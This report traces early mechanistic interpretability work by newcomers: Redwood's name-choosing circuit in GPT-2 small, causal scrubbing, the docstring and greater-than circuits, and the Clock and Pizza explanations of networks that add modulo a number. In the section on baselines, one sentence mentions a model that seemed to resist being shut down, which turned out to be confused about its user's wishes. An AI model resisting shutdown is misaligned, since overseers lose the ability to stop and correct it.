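# Did the newcomers' interpretability research of 2022 to 2024 last?

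## Newcomers, circuits and features: what the dispute is about

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, by examining and altering its internal parts. A neural network is a program made of millions or billions of numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody can tell what these numbers are for just by looking at them. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the field's name to Chris Olah, who introduced it in a series of articles he and other OpenAI researchers began in 2020. Some of that group moved to Anthropic, another AI company, where they described their aim as working back from a trained network to something like readable source code.

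Between 2022 and 2024, many students, independent researchers and participants in short training programmes took up interpretability research. They mostly studied small models and often published on internet forums. Critics say much of their work was redundant, confined to toy tasks and weakly tested. Defenders reply that some of it started lines of research that large laboratories later joined.

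There is no single answer to whether the work lasted, because a result can last in one respect and fail in another. A description of a tiny network that adds numbers may be correct in every detail but not help anyone understand a larger one. A paper may send many researchers in a new direction even if its interpretation of its own experiment is wrong. An account may also be right about only one small model. In 2022, Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, worked out how a small language model chooses between two names in a sentence. Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022), in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, admitted that Redwood did not yet know how often those findings applied to other models or tasks.

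### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

Nearly all the networks in question are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a list of numbers for each token, and revises those lists in a series of layers. At the end it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers and runs on an ordinary laptop. It predicts "Bob" as the next word after "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to".

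A model's parameters are the numbers set by training. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. When GPT-2 small processes the word "Alice", for example, the 768 numbers it has for that token after the fifth layer are activations. A different sentence produces different activations, but the parameters stay the same. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that a network is a black box only in a limited sense, because anyone with the model can see all of these numbers, though it is hard to know what they mean.

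An attention head is part of a layer that lets each token take information from earlier tokens. GPT-2 small has twelve in every layer. The best-known kind is the induction head, which Anthropic's researchers described in 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain it with the sequence "ABABA". Some heads search for an earlier "A", others attend to the token that followed it, and together they lead the model to predict "B".

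A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Redwood's circuit for the sentence about Bob and Alice is a set of attention heads with different jobs. Some detect that "Alice" occurs twice, others steer the model away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the full network's behaviour it reproduces when everything else is disabled. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some researchers set a stricter standard and require a complete causal path from input to output. Most of the field's early work would fail this standard, including induction heads, which do not explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

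A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers tend to look for a feature as a direction in the activations, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons, rather than as a single neuron.

Researchers can test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its contribution with zero, an average, or a value from another input. For example, they might ablate a single attention head and see whether GPT-2 small still answers "Bob". But when Redwood's researchers ablated the heads that they thought were mainly responsible for choosing the name, the model's performance fell surprisingly little, because other heads changed their behaviour and compensated. A small drop after an ablation is therefore poor evidence that the ablated part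 did not contribute.

Activation patching replaces an internal value from one run of a model with the value from another. Nanda's example in the Wiblin interview uses two questions, which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Babe Ruth plays. The experimenter runs the model on the Babe Ruth question but gives one chunk of it the values from the Michael Jordan run. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that chunk carries the relevant knowledge.

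Such experiments need a measure of how far the answer moved, and the usual one is the logit difference, the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. For the sentence about the apple it is

logit difference = logit("Bob") − logit("Alice").

A logit difference of 0 means the model has no preference between the names. A difference of 1.85 means odds of about 6 to 1 for "Bob", since the odds are *e* raised to the difference. In a comment under *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, a post about the Redwood work, one of the researchers reported that the average logit difference fell to 1.854, half of the original, when many of the model's internal values were replaced in a test. The standard deviation was 2.127, larger than the average, so "half the behaviour survived" was fair for the mean but described many individual sentences poorly.

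The sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features without deciding beforehand which ones to look for. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Suppose *x* is a list of 768 activations and the dictionary has 16,000 entries. In the basic version the autoencoder computes 16,000 strengths *f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*), rebuilds the activations as *x̂* = *Df* + *c*, and learns *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* by making

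|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ · (sum of the strengths)

as small as possible. The squared term rewards accurate rebuilding. The penalty, whose weight is λ, pushes most strengths to zero, so that perhaps a few dozen entries describe any one activation. A researcher then reads the texts on which an entry is strongest and gives it a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The label is a hypothesis, and nothing in the training guarantees that it is right.

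A steering vector is a direction added to or subtracted from a model's activations to change its behaviour. For example, one can average the activations over some cheerful sentences, subtract the average over some gloomy ones, and add the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes. If the vector works, the text is more cheerful.

### Who came, and why to this field

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the older academic study of language models, the newcomers came from outside language research or outside machine learning. Many had heard arguments that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence and that understanding the models would lower the danger. Charities of the effective altruism movement gave millions in grants for this research. Until mid-2023, most of it appeared on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups or at invitation-only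 workshops. Some people argued against formal publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities.

Interpretability research was also cheap to begin, because small models cost almost nothing to run. An experimenter can repeat a run exactly with one thing changed, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. When Redwood announced REMIX, a research programme for the winter of 2022–23, it asked applicants for some Python and linear algebra but no experience of interpretability, and offered housing, travel and pay. Participants were to replicate results about induction heads on the second day and some of the findings about Bob and Alice on the fifth, before starting their own research. The organisers thought it plausible that participants would make important discoveries, because the field was so small.

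In the same announcement, Buck Shlegeris, one of the organisers, warned that Redwood had chosen its behaviours because they looked easy to explain. He called this "streetlight interpretability", after the streetlight effect, the habit of studying what is easy to study instead of what matters most. He suspected that models get most of their performance from "huge piles of correlations and heuristics", which no simple circuit would describe. He still thought further examples were useful, but could believe that they would become less so after about ten more projects.

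As late as 2024, Bereska and Gavves found in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that the most accessible introductions for beginners were scattered across blog posts and lists. Nanda wrote many of these, as well as TransformerLens, a free software library for reading and changing a language model's activations. His *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gave people without a supervisor something to work on. He promoted the list in the talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, saying "there's just a lot of stuff you can mess around with". A reader turned it into the *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability*, partly to help people avoid duplicating work. Calvin University pointed students on a spring 2023 course to the list and to an interpretability hackathon. By July 2024 the list was out of date, and Nanda added a note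 that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems, in part because it did not discuss sparse autoencoders.

The number of newcomers is hard to establish because the available figures count different things. The figure for REMIX, 30 to 50 participants, is what was planned in October 2022, not a count of who attended, though Redwood Research confirms that the month-long programme ran that winter. Better numbers exist for MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors and which Saphra and Wiegreffe call a key point of entry. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports 429 applicants and 63 accepted scholars. The scholars worked on every branch of AI safety, but 52% of their presentations featured interpretability, so perhaps 33 people worked on it if each gave one presentation. The organisers estimated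 that technical AI safety had about 500 researchers in total, so this one cohort was equal to roughly an eighth of the field. They also planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" in later cohorts.

Few of these scholars were complete novices. Almost half were students, 28% had a doctorate or were working towards one, and only 3% had no college education. Mentors judged that 77% of the 56 scholars they assessed could produce a first-author paper at a top conference within a year. This was a forecast, and the mentors had a stake in the result.

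Several of the mentors were new to the role too. MATS's *Winter 2024* page lists 20 mentors for that cohort, 16 of them new to the programme. Nanda, by contrast, took scholars repeatedly. The Inside View's podcast interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* mentions a time when he mentored nine people at once, and MATS's page *Neel Nanda* gives a total of about 60 scholars, including cohorts after 2024. His taste in problems must have shaped a fair part of what newcomers did.

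Wiblin wrote in 2025 that the field as a whole, including laboratories and universities, had grown from a handful of researchers five years earlier to hundreds. None of these figures counts the hackathon entries, forum posts and abandoned projects of people outside any programme. The total number of beginners' projects is therefore unknown, and the share that succeeded cannot be calculated.

### Whose result is it?

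Credit is difficult to assign because people moved between labs and independent work, and worked together. Nanda is the clearest example. According to MATS's *AI Interpretability* page, he worked on transformer circuits at Anthropic, then independently on how small networks learn arithmetic and on tools and teaching material, before joining Google DeepMind. His independent work drew partly on what he had learned in a lab, and the scholars he later mentored were advised by a lab employee. The 2024 paper on how language models refuse requests, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, lists him last of seven authors.

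Some techniques are also older than the papers that made them popular. Nanda, in a guide to the field, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper on editing a model's knowledge, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two academic teams had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Histories of the sparse autoencoder also differ. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the rush of follow-up work to Anthropic's 2023 report. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite both Anthropic and an independent team, Cunningham and colleagues, for bringing the method to language models with billions of parameters, and add that the underlying mathematics goes back decades.

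Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers into communities by the background of the lead authors. This report uses a similar rule, with the emphasis on people's positions when they did the work. A result counts as community-produced if those who did most of the work, normally the first or joint first authors, were then independent researchers, students or participants in a training programme, and were not employees of a large laboratory. It still counts if they had a mentor from a laboratory, though the mentor deserves a mention, or if an author took a job afterwards. Doctoral students working on a university group's established programme count as academic researchers.

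By this rule, the refusal paper and the Cunningham team's autoencoders are community-produced, though the refusal paper had a laboratory mentor and Anthropic had a parallel effort on autoencoders. The work on induction heads is Anthropic's. Three other cases are mixed, and for these it is more useful to say who did what than to apply a label. Redwood's circuit came from outside the large laboratories, but Redwood had its own software and research staff. Nanda analysed the arithmetic networks as an independent researcher who had trained at a laboratory. The studies of a network that had learned to play the board game Othello began in a university group and continued with Nanda's independent work.

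### Five tests of durability

Barez and colleagues note recent demands that interpretability produce falsifiable, reproducible claims. Five tests make these demands specific enough to apply to a single finding. The first three show whether a result is durable, meaning that it can be repeated, holds up when the methods change, and transfers to other settings. The fourth, comparison with a baseline, helps show whether the result is useful. The fifth is influence, which is separate from both durability and usefulness.

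1. *Repetition by others.* People outside the original team run the same experiment on the same model and get the same result. This catches programming errors, lucky random starting points and hand-picked examples. It does not catch a mistaken interpretation, since a misleading experiment will mislead the next team in the same way.

2. *Survival under changed methods.* Suppose a circuit looks faithful when researchers ablate the other heads with average values. It should not fall apart when they use values from another input, or when they measure probabilities instead of logit differences. If it does, the finding is partly about the measurement. An explanation that looks right on the evidence shown but fails on wider tests is an interpretability illusion.

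3. *Transfer to other models or inputs.* The circuit for Bob and Alice might reappear in a larger model, or still operate when the sentence has three names in it. Transfer can be partial. The same heads may not exist in the second model while the same procedure does, or only the search method may carry over, and these are successes of very different size.

4. *Advantage over a simple baseline.* A baseline is a simpler method against which a new one must be compared. For the cheerful steering vector it would be a prompt that asks the model to be cheerful. Nanda told Wiblin of a project at Google DeepMind on a model that seemed to resist being shut down. The team began by reading the model's written reasoning and varying the instructions. This showed that the model was confused about what its user wanted, and the team never needed to look at the internals. An explanation can fail this test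 and be perfectly true.

5. *Influence on later work.* Citations measure attention. A better sign is that later researchers could not have done their own work in the same way without the result. Even then the result may be partly wrong, and Nanda's example in the same interview is the 2022 paper on editing knowledge, ROME, from David Bau's academic group. Its method made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and when somebody asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome. It looked as though the researchers had rewritten a fact. Later work found that if a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model would answer "Rome" to that too. On Nanda's reading the edit had drowned out the old fact without removing it. He nevertheless regards the paper as important early work, in part because it helped researchers learn how to intervene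 on a model's internals.

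## 2022: what a circuit claim had to show

Redwood's account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names set the pattern for the single-task studies that newcomers wrote afterwards. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called the task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*, since the missing name is the indirect object of the verb. For example, the right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". They chose the task partly because a person can write down a procedure for it: list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They wanted to know whether the model does something similar.

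GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, which the researchers generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it for GPT-2 small because a one-token answer is easy to score and there is a known circuit to compare results with.

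### How "Mary" reaches the output

An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for every token so far. Where a key matches the query, the head attends to that token and copies a value from it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, a form of activation patching restricted to one route through the network, to trace which heads feed which. They ran the model on a second sentence with three unrelated names, took one head's output from that run, and inserted it into the original run only where that head fed a chosen later component. If the logit difference dropped, the route had carried something the task needed. They began with the heads that write directly to the output, then looked for the heads that influence those, and so on back to the names.

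The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Four induction heads produce much the same result indirectly. Two previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it, and the induction heads detect that information. Both the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads pass on the position of the first "John". At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this position and write it into the queries of three name-mover heads. The name movers then attend to "Mary" more than to "John", and copy what they attend to.

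The remaining ten heads fit the simple procedure less well. Two negative name movers lower the score of the right name, which Wang and colleagues guess may be a hedge against confident mistakes. Eight backup name movers contribute little until researchers disable the regular ones.

The best evidence for this story concerns the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, so that the position they passed on, or the name, or both, pointed to the wrong person. The results roughly fitted

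logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each term is 1 if the signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and the name term is 0 if the name is a random one. With both reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16. By changing four heads, the researchers had made the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". It is hard to see how this could happen if they had badly misjudged what those heads do.

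The account does not cover the rest of each layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but the model could no longer do the task when they disabled all the later ones together.

### What 87% leaves open

Wang and colleagues knew that explanations of networks can look convincing and be wrong, and they set three criteria for their own. One was faithfulness, which meant that the circuit alone should do as well as the whole model. To test this, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the whole model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the difference.

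Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4.0 and a proposed circuit keeps 3.4, so its faithfulness is 3.4 / 4.0, or 85%. The circuit depends on a head A, and the model has a backup head B, outside the circuit, which is idle as long as A works. Removing A from the circuit reduces the logit difference to 0, but removing A from the whole model reduces it only to 3.8, because B takes over. Faithfulness does not measure this difference, since it would be 85% with or without B.

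When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by just 5% because other components compensated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), from DeepMind, later described this kind of self-repair in language models as a general obstacle to judging what a component contributes.

Completeness, their second criterion, is meant to catch such cases. For any set of heads *K* within the circuit, removing *K* from the circuit and removing *K* from the model should leave similar logit differences. There are too many sets to test them all. The gap between the two logit differences was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers built sets one head at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. (The faithfulness score was also 87%, by coincidence.) This showed that the circuit was missing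 something, but the sets mixed heads from several classes, so the researchers could not tell what it was.

The third criterion, minimality, requires each head in the circuit to matter once some set of other heads is removed. Every head passed, but the threshold was low. Removing a head only had to change the circuit's score by about 1% of the original logit difference, in either direction. One of the three name movers passed even though removing it after the other two raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

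Of the three, faithfulness is the easiest to compute and quote, but the paper's own figures show how poorly it distinguishes between circuits. Without the two negative name movers, the circuit's logit difference is 4.07, which is 0.51 above the model's. With them, it is 0.46 below. The gap is about the same size either way, even though the two heads clearly affect the answer. A cruder circuit with half as many heads, and no backup or negative ones, was also about as faithful as the full one. Completeness tests on random sets and whole classes did distinguish the two, but both did badly under the head-by-head search.

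Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would make mistakes. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should confuse it. When they inserted a short sentence about Mary having a good day, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the sentence was about John. The prediction was right, though the researchers admitted that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit. They reported less about whether the circuit appears in other models. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, a few heads also wrote directly to the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

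### Causal scrubbing

Each class of heads had its own experiments, but no single test covered the whole explanation, including what each part was supposed to compute. In December 2022 Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues proposed one in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. They reasoned that an explanation of a network implies that many of its internal values are interchangeable.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and answers whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Someone proposes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results, while the third number and part C do not affect the answer. Causal scrubbing tests this hypothesis as follows.

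1. Write the explanation as a diagram of steps and match each step to a part of the network.
2. Pick a random input, say (5, 6, 7).
3. Start at the output and work backwards. Give each matched part the value it has on another random input for which its step has the same result. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, since 8 is also greater than 3. Treat whatever feeds that part in the same way, with fresh inputs.
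4. Give each part that the explanation leaves out its value on any random input.
5. Run the network with all these replacements at once, repeat for many inputs, and compare the average loss (the penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability) with the loss of the untouched network.

If the explanation is right, the loss should not change. This is stricter than a faithfulness test because the explanation must correctly identify both the components and the information they carry. Redwood preferred values from real inputs over averages because an average removes variation and can put the network in a state that no input produces.

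The team tested the method on induction heads in a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses a text about the Dursleys, a name the model splits into " D", "urs" and "ley". After "Mrs. Durs", the model should predict "ley". In the standard explanation, a previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of the earlier "ley" also holds information about "urs". At the new "urs", an induction head in the second layer matches the current token to that information and copies "ley". Its query should therefore depend only on the current token, its key only on the previous-token head, and its value only on the token it copies.

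With the network untouched, the loss on a selection of suitable texts was 0.160. When the induction heads received unrelated text, it was 0.213. The difference, 0.053, is what these heads contribute, and the score of an explanation is the share of it that survives scrubbing:

share recovered = (0.213 − loss after scrubbing) / 0.053.

Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90%, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. Tested together, they recovered 35%, with a loss of about 0.194. Some of the people who first described induction heads had been asked to guess the result beforehand, and their guesses were roughly right.

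The team then revised the explanation. First they allowed for the average effect of the other first-layer heads on a token, and recovered 62%. Then they let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens instead of one, on the theory that the heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, and recovered 76%. Leaving four first-layer heads unscrubbed raised this to 91%, but that version made no claim about how those heads work. The last version claimed that three of them act on the queries as if they attended only to the current token, and it recovered 86%.

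The drop from 91% to 86% was an improvement because the lower-scoring explanation was more informative. An "explanation" on which every value matters would score 100% but explain nothing, so a percentage from causal scrubbing means little unless we know how specific the explanation was. The 86% also came after four rounds of revision against the same score, on one very small model.

A wrong explanation can also pass the test. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them a component detects. It can also give too high a score to an explanation that omits a counteracting part, such as the negative name movers. Some months after publication, one of the researchers wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the numbers. A score of 95% would have persuaded them that an explanation was basically correct, but below that they could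 not say whether a partly correct explanation was useful.

Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the study of names, applied causal scrubbing to its circuit. He scrubbed the attention heads outside the circuit but, like the original study, left the MLPs alone. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, later called Redwood's results on the circuit "mediocre". He thought causal scrubbing had mainly produced negative results, which led Redwood to give up interpretability a few months later. He also thought few others had adopted the method because it was tiresome to implement and made people's explanations look bad. A reply listed several uses on tiny models, where some explanations had held up well, but did not dispute that low scores put people off.

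### Two circuits by programme participants

So Redwood was losing faith in this kind of research just as newcomers were taking it up. Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also dates from December 2022. Each post in the sequence made the case for a research area and listed problems in it. One was about finding circuits "in the wild", as Redwood had done. Others recommended studying toy language models and networks trained on algorithmic problems, or covered neurons that respond to several unrelated things and how abilities form during training. Newcomers who chose a small model were therefore following advice, and could do so without believing that only small models mattered. The nearest later equivalent, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), has 29 authors, including Nanda.

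Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, whom Nanda mentored in the winter 2022 cohort of MATS, found their task with the list in mind. They published *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* in 2023. A docstring is the description a programmer writes under the first line of a function. One common format lists the function's arguments, or inputs, in their original order. If the first line has "size, files" and the docstring has just described "size", the next name should be "files". Heimersheim and Janiak picked this task because a four-layer toy model could do it but a three-layer one could not.

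The researchers replaced names in one place at a time and patched activations to see where the information went. In the docstring, an induction head finds the last argument described, "size". In the function's first line, two heads carry "size" forward to the argument after it, "files". Two heads in the last layer use both pieces of information to attend to "files" and copy it. One head does two of these jobs, acting as an induction head in the docstring and much like a previous-token head in the first line. This was a new observation, and a reason not to assume that a head always does the same job.

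The quantitative support was weaker. Heimersheim and Janiak added extra arguments to exclude two simpler strategies, and the model's accuracy fell from about 75% to 56%. When they patched every head outside their eight-head circuit from altered prompts, accuracy was 42%, compared with 17% for guessing. Adding three more heads raised it to 58%, slightly above the full model's 56%, and removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%. The eight heads were evidently not the whole mechanism, and the post opens with a warning that the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance. Heimersheim and Janiak mentioned causal scrubbing as a possible next step but used a coarser check. *Docstring official*, a documentation page for software that replicates the result, points out that they measured the performance of the heads and not of the particular connections between them.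 Heimersheim and Janiak did not test minimality either, though the circuit passed such a test in the later *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*.

The second study came out of Redwood's REMIX programme. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 makes sense. They subtracted the total probability of the impossible end years from that of the possible ones, and the difference averaged 81.7%. In their circuit, a few attention heads attend to "32" and pass it to the MLPs of the last four layers, which raise the scores of larger numbers. The main computation therefore happens in the MLPs, which the study of names had not studied.

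Hanna and colleagues first let the real sentence reach the output only through the circuit, and gave the rest of the model a version in which the war began in 1701. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. Then they gave the circuit the 1701 version and the rest of the model the real sentence. The score fell to −36.6%, which means the model now gave impossible years more probability than possible ones. This second experiment improves on a faithfulness score alone, because a strong backup outside the circuit would have kept the score up.

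They also tested the same connections on other prompts. These recovered 98.8% of performance on a reworded sentence and 88.9% on one about a range of prices, but only 67.8% on a rising series of numbers, until the researchers added one more MLP and two heads. The circuit also accounts for a mistake. If a war "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the answer should be below 32, but GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and still predicts a larger number. Hanna and colleagues could not establish how the MLPs do the comparison. The model represents the years in numerical order, but removing the directions that held this order barely changed performance. The MLPs may just be looking up memorised answers.

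Both studies count as community-produced, and both acknowledged their gaps. Neither reported searching for the sets of heads that would most damage its explanation, although that search had produced the most worrying number in the study of names. Neither tested a second model. Hanna and colleagues said that larger models would be needed to confirm their results, and in 2023 the critic Stephen Casper criticized the whole field for relying on toy tasks, among other things. The studies also didn't check whether their scores would hold under a different kind of ablation. This matters because the three circuits' scores use different measures and ablations: a logit difference with averages filled in, a difference in probability with the year 1701 filled in, and an accuracy with values from altered prompts. A score of 87% for one circuit and 89% for another therefore doesn't show that the second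 explanation is better, or even that the two are about equally good.

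## 2022 to 2025: rival explanations of networks trained on arithmetic

The studies of GPT-2 small explained parts of single behaviours in a model with many others. Some researchers instead studied small networks trained on simple tasks, which they could hope to explain completely. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) analysed a small transformer that had learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number and keeping the remainder. On a clock face, for example, the fixed number is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

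*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the conference version of the post, with three more authors, two of them at the University of California, Berkeley. Nanda and colleagues gave a talk on it at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which rated it a top-25% paper.

### Addition on a circle

The main network has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give their sum modulo 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, which means it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. OpenAI researchers had discovered this delayed jump, which they called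 grokking, and nobody knew why it happened.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds by rotating. To add inputs *a* and *b*, it uses an angle *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency.

1. The network looks up the cosine and sine of *wa* and *wb*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these together, using the school identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and the matching one for the sine.
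3. The output layer gives each candidate answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The example here is 3 + 5 modulo 7, with *k* = 1 and therefore *w* = 2π/7. Step 2 gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62, which is the cosine of 2π·8/7, so the network has the angle for 8 without representing the number 8 itself. Step 3 then scores each *c* by cos(2π(8 − *c*)/7). At *c* = 1 the angle is 2π·7/7, a full turn, so the score is 1, the maximum. No other *c* from 0 to 6 makes 8 − *c* a multiple of 7, so every other answer scores less. The table also shows the effect of adding a second wave, with *k* = 2.

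| *c* | 8 − *c* | score, *k* = 1 | score, *k* = 2 | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **7** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 6 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 5 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The two waves peak together only at the right answer, so the lead over the runner-up grows from 0.38 with one wave to 1.60 with both. Extra waves are badly needed with 113 numbers, because a single wave would give the runner-up a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

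The evidence for this algorithm was unusually good. A cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies account for almost all of the matrix that converts the activations of the 512 neurons into the 113 scores. Along those ten directions, the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) explained over 90% of the variance in the MLP's activations. When Nanda and colleagues erased any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss rose significantly. When they erased everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, which strongly suggests that the five frequencies were what mattered and the rest was noise. By contrast, GPT-2 small had done worse on the task with names when Redwood reduced it to the proposed circuit.

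They then used the algorithm to study grokking. Throughout training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies, although its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. The memorised answers disappeared and the loss on unseen pairs dropped only after the circuit was in place. The likely cause is weight decay, which constantly shrinks the parameters during training and so favours solutions that need less weight. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure, and with enough training data there was no delay. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and they had to know which frequencies the finished network would use before they could compute their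 measures.

The post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, had made the more ambitious suggestion that large models learn through many small jumps of this kind, which combine into a smooth curve. Nanda labelled this speculation and was much more confident about the algorithm.

### A second way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks at MIT on addition modulo 59. Their standard one-layer transformer used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which they named the Clock, so an outside team had found the same result with a different modulus. Zhong, Liu and colleagues also trained a network whose attention heads gave every token the same weight regardless of the input. This network also put numbers on circles and added perfectly, but it used a different method.

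The Clock has to multiply one input's cosine by the other's, and attention makes such multiplication possible. Without it, a network has to make do with sums and with neurons that output max(0, *x*), from which it can easily build an absolute value but not a product. The second network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line is nearest, or which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. The score for *c* is then

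|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first makes the Pizza's answer less certain when the two inputs are far apart on the circle. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. With one wave, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, but the Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. The last score is low because 2 and 6 are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices meet.

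This difference let Zhong and colleagues use the networks' outputs to distinguish Clock from Pizza. When they restricted the second network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, while the Clock formula explained 75%. The network got only 32.8% of sums right with one circle but 91.4% with three, because two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle may not be opposite on another.

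To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers that mixed normal attention with constant attention. Networks with mostly normal attention learned the Clock, those with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza, and the switch was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed a larger share of normal attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues thought this was because extra width makes the MLP more capable but does less for attention. They also thought some networks near the boundary might use both algorithms.

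Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that added perfectly had numbers arranged in clean circles, and the share in deeper ones was between 6% and 12%. These figures depend on a strict definition of a circle and include networks with artificially weakened attention, so they are not rates for ordinary transformers. Still, Zhong and colleagues left most of the non-circular solutions unexplained. The 2022 result was right about its own network and others like it, but researchers could not use it to predict how a new network would add.

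### Representations or cosets?

Modular addition is a group, a set of operations in which doing two in a row is equivalent to doing a third, and each has an opposite that undoes it. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The order of operations matters in S₅, so swapping the first two objects and then reversing the last four gives a different result from reversing first and then swapping.

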